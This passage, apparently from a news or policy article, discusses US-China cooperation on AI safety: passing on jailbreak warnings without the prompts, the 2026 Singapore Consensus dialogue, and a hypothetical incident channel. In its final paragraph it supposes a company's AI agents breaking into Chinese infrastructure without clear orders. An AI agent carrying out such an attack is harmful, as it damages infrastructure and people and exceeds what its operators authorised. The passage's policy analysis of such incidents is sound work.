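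A government or an independent scientific body could pass on a general warning without including the prompts. The developer could then run its own tests and strengthen its next model, but it could not strengthen the copies people had already downloaded.

There is already some contact on less sensitive subjects. The Forum's Chris Meserole sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus with scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They discussed research priorities, which did not require exchanging jailbreaks or trade secrets.

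An accident involving AI agents would require cooperation of both kinds. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, the company would know from its records whether it had ordered the attack, but Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. The planned incident channel could help, but only if the company told its own government quickly and let officials pass on some of its records. Those records might contain trade secrets or details the government considers too sensitive for China to see.
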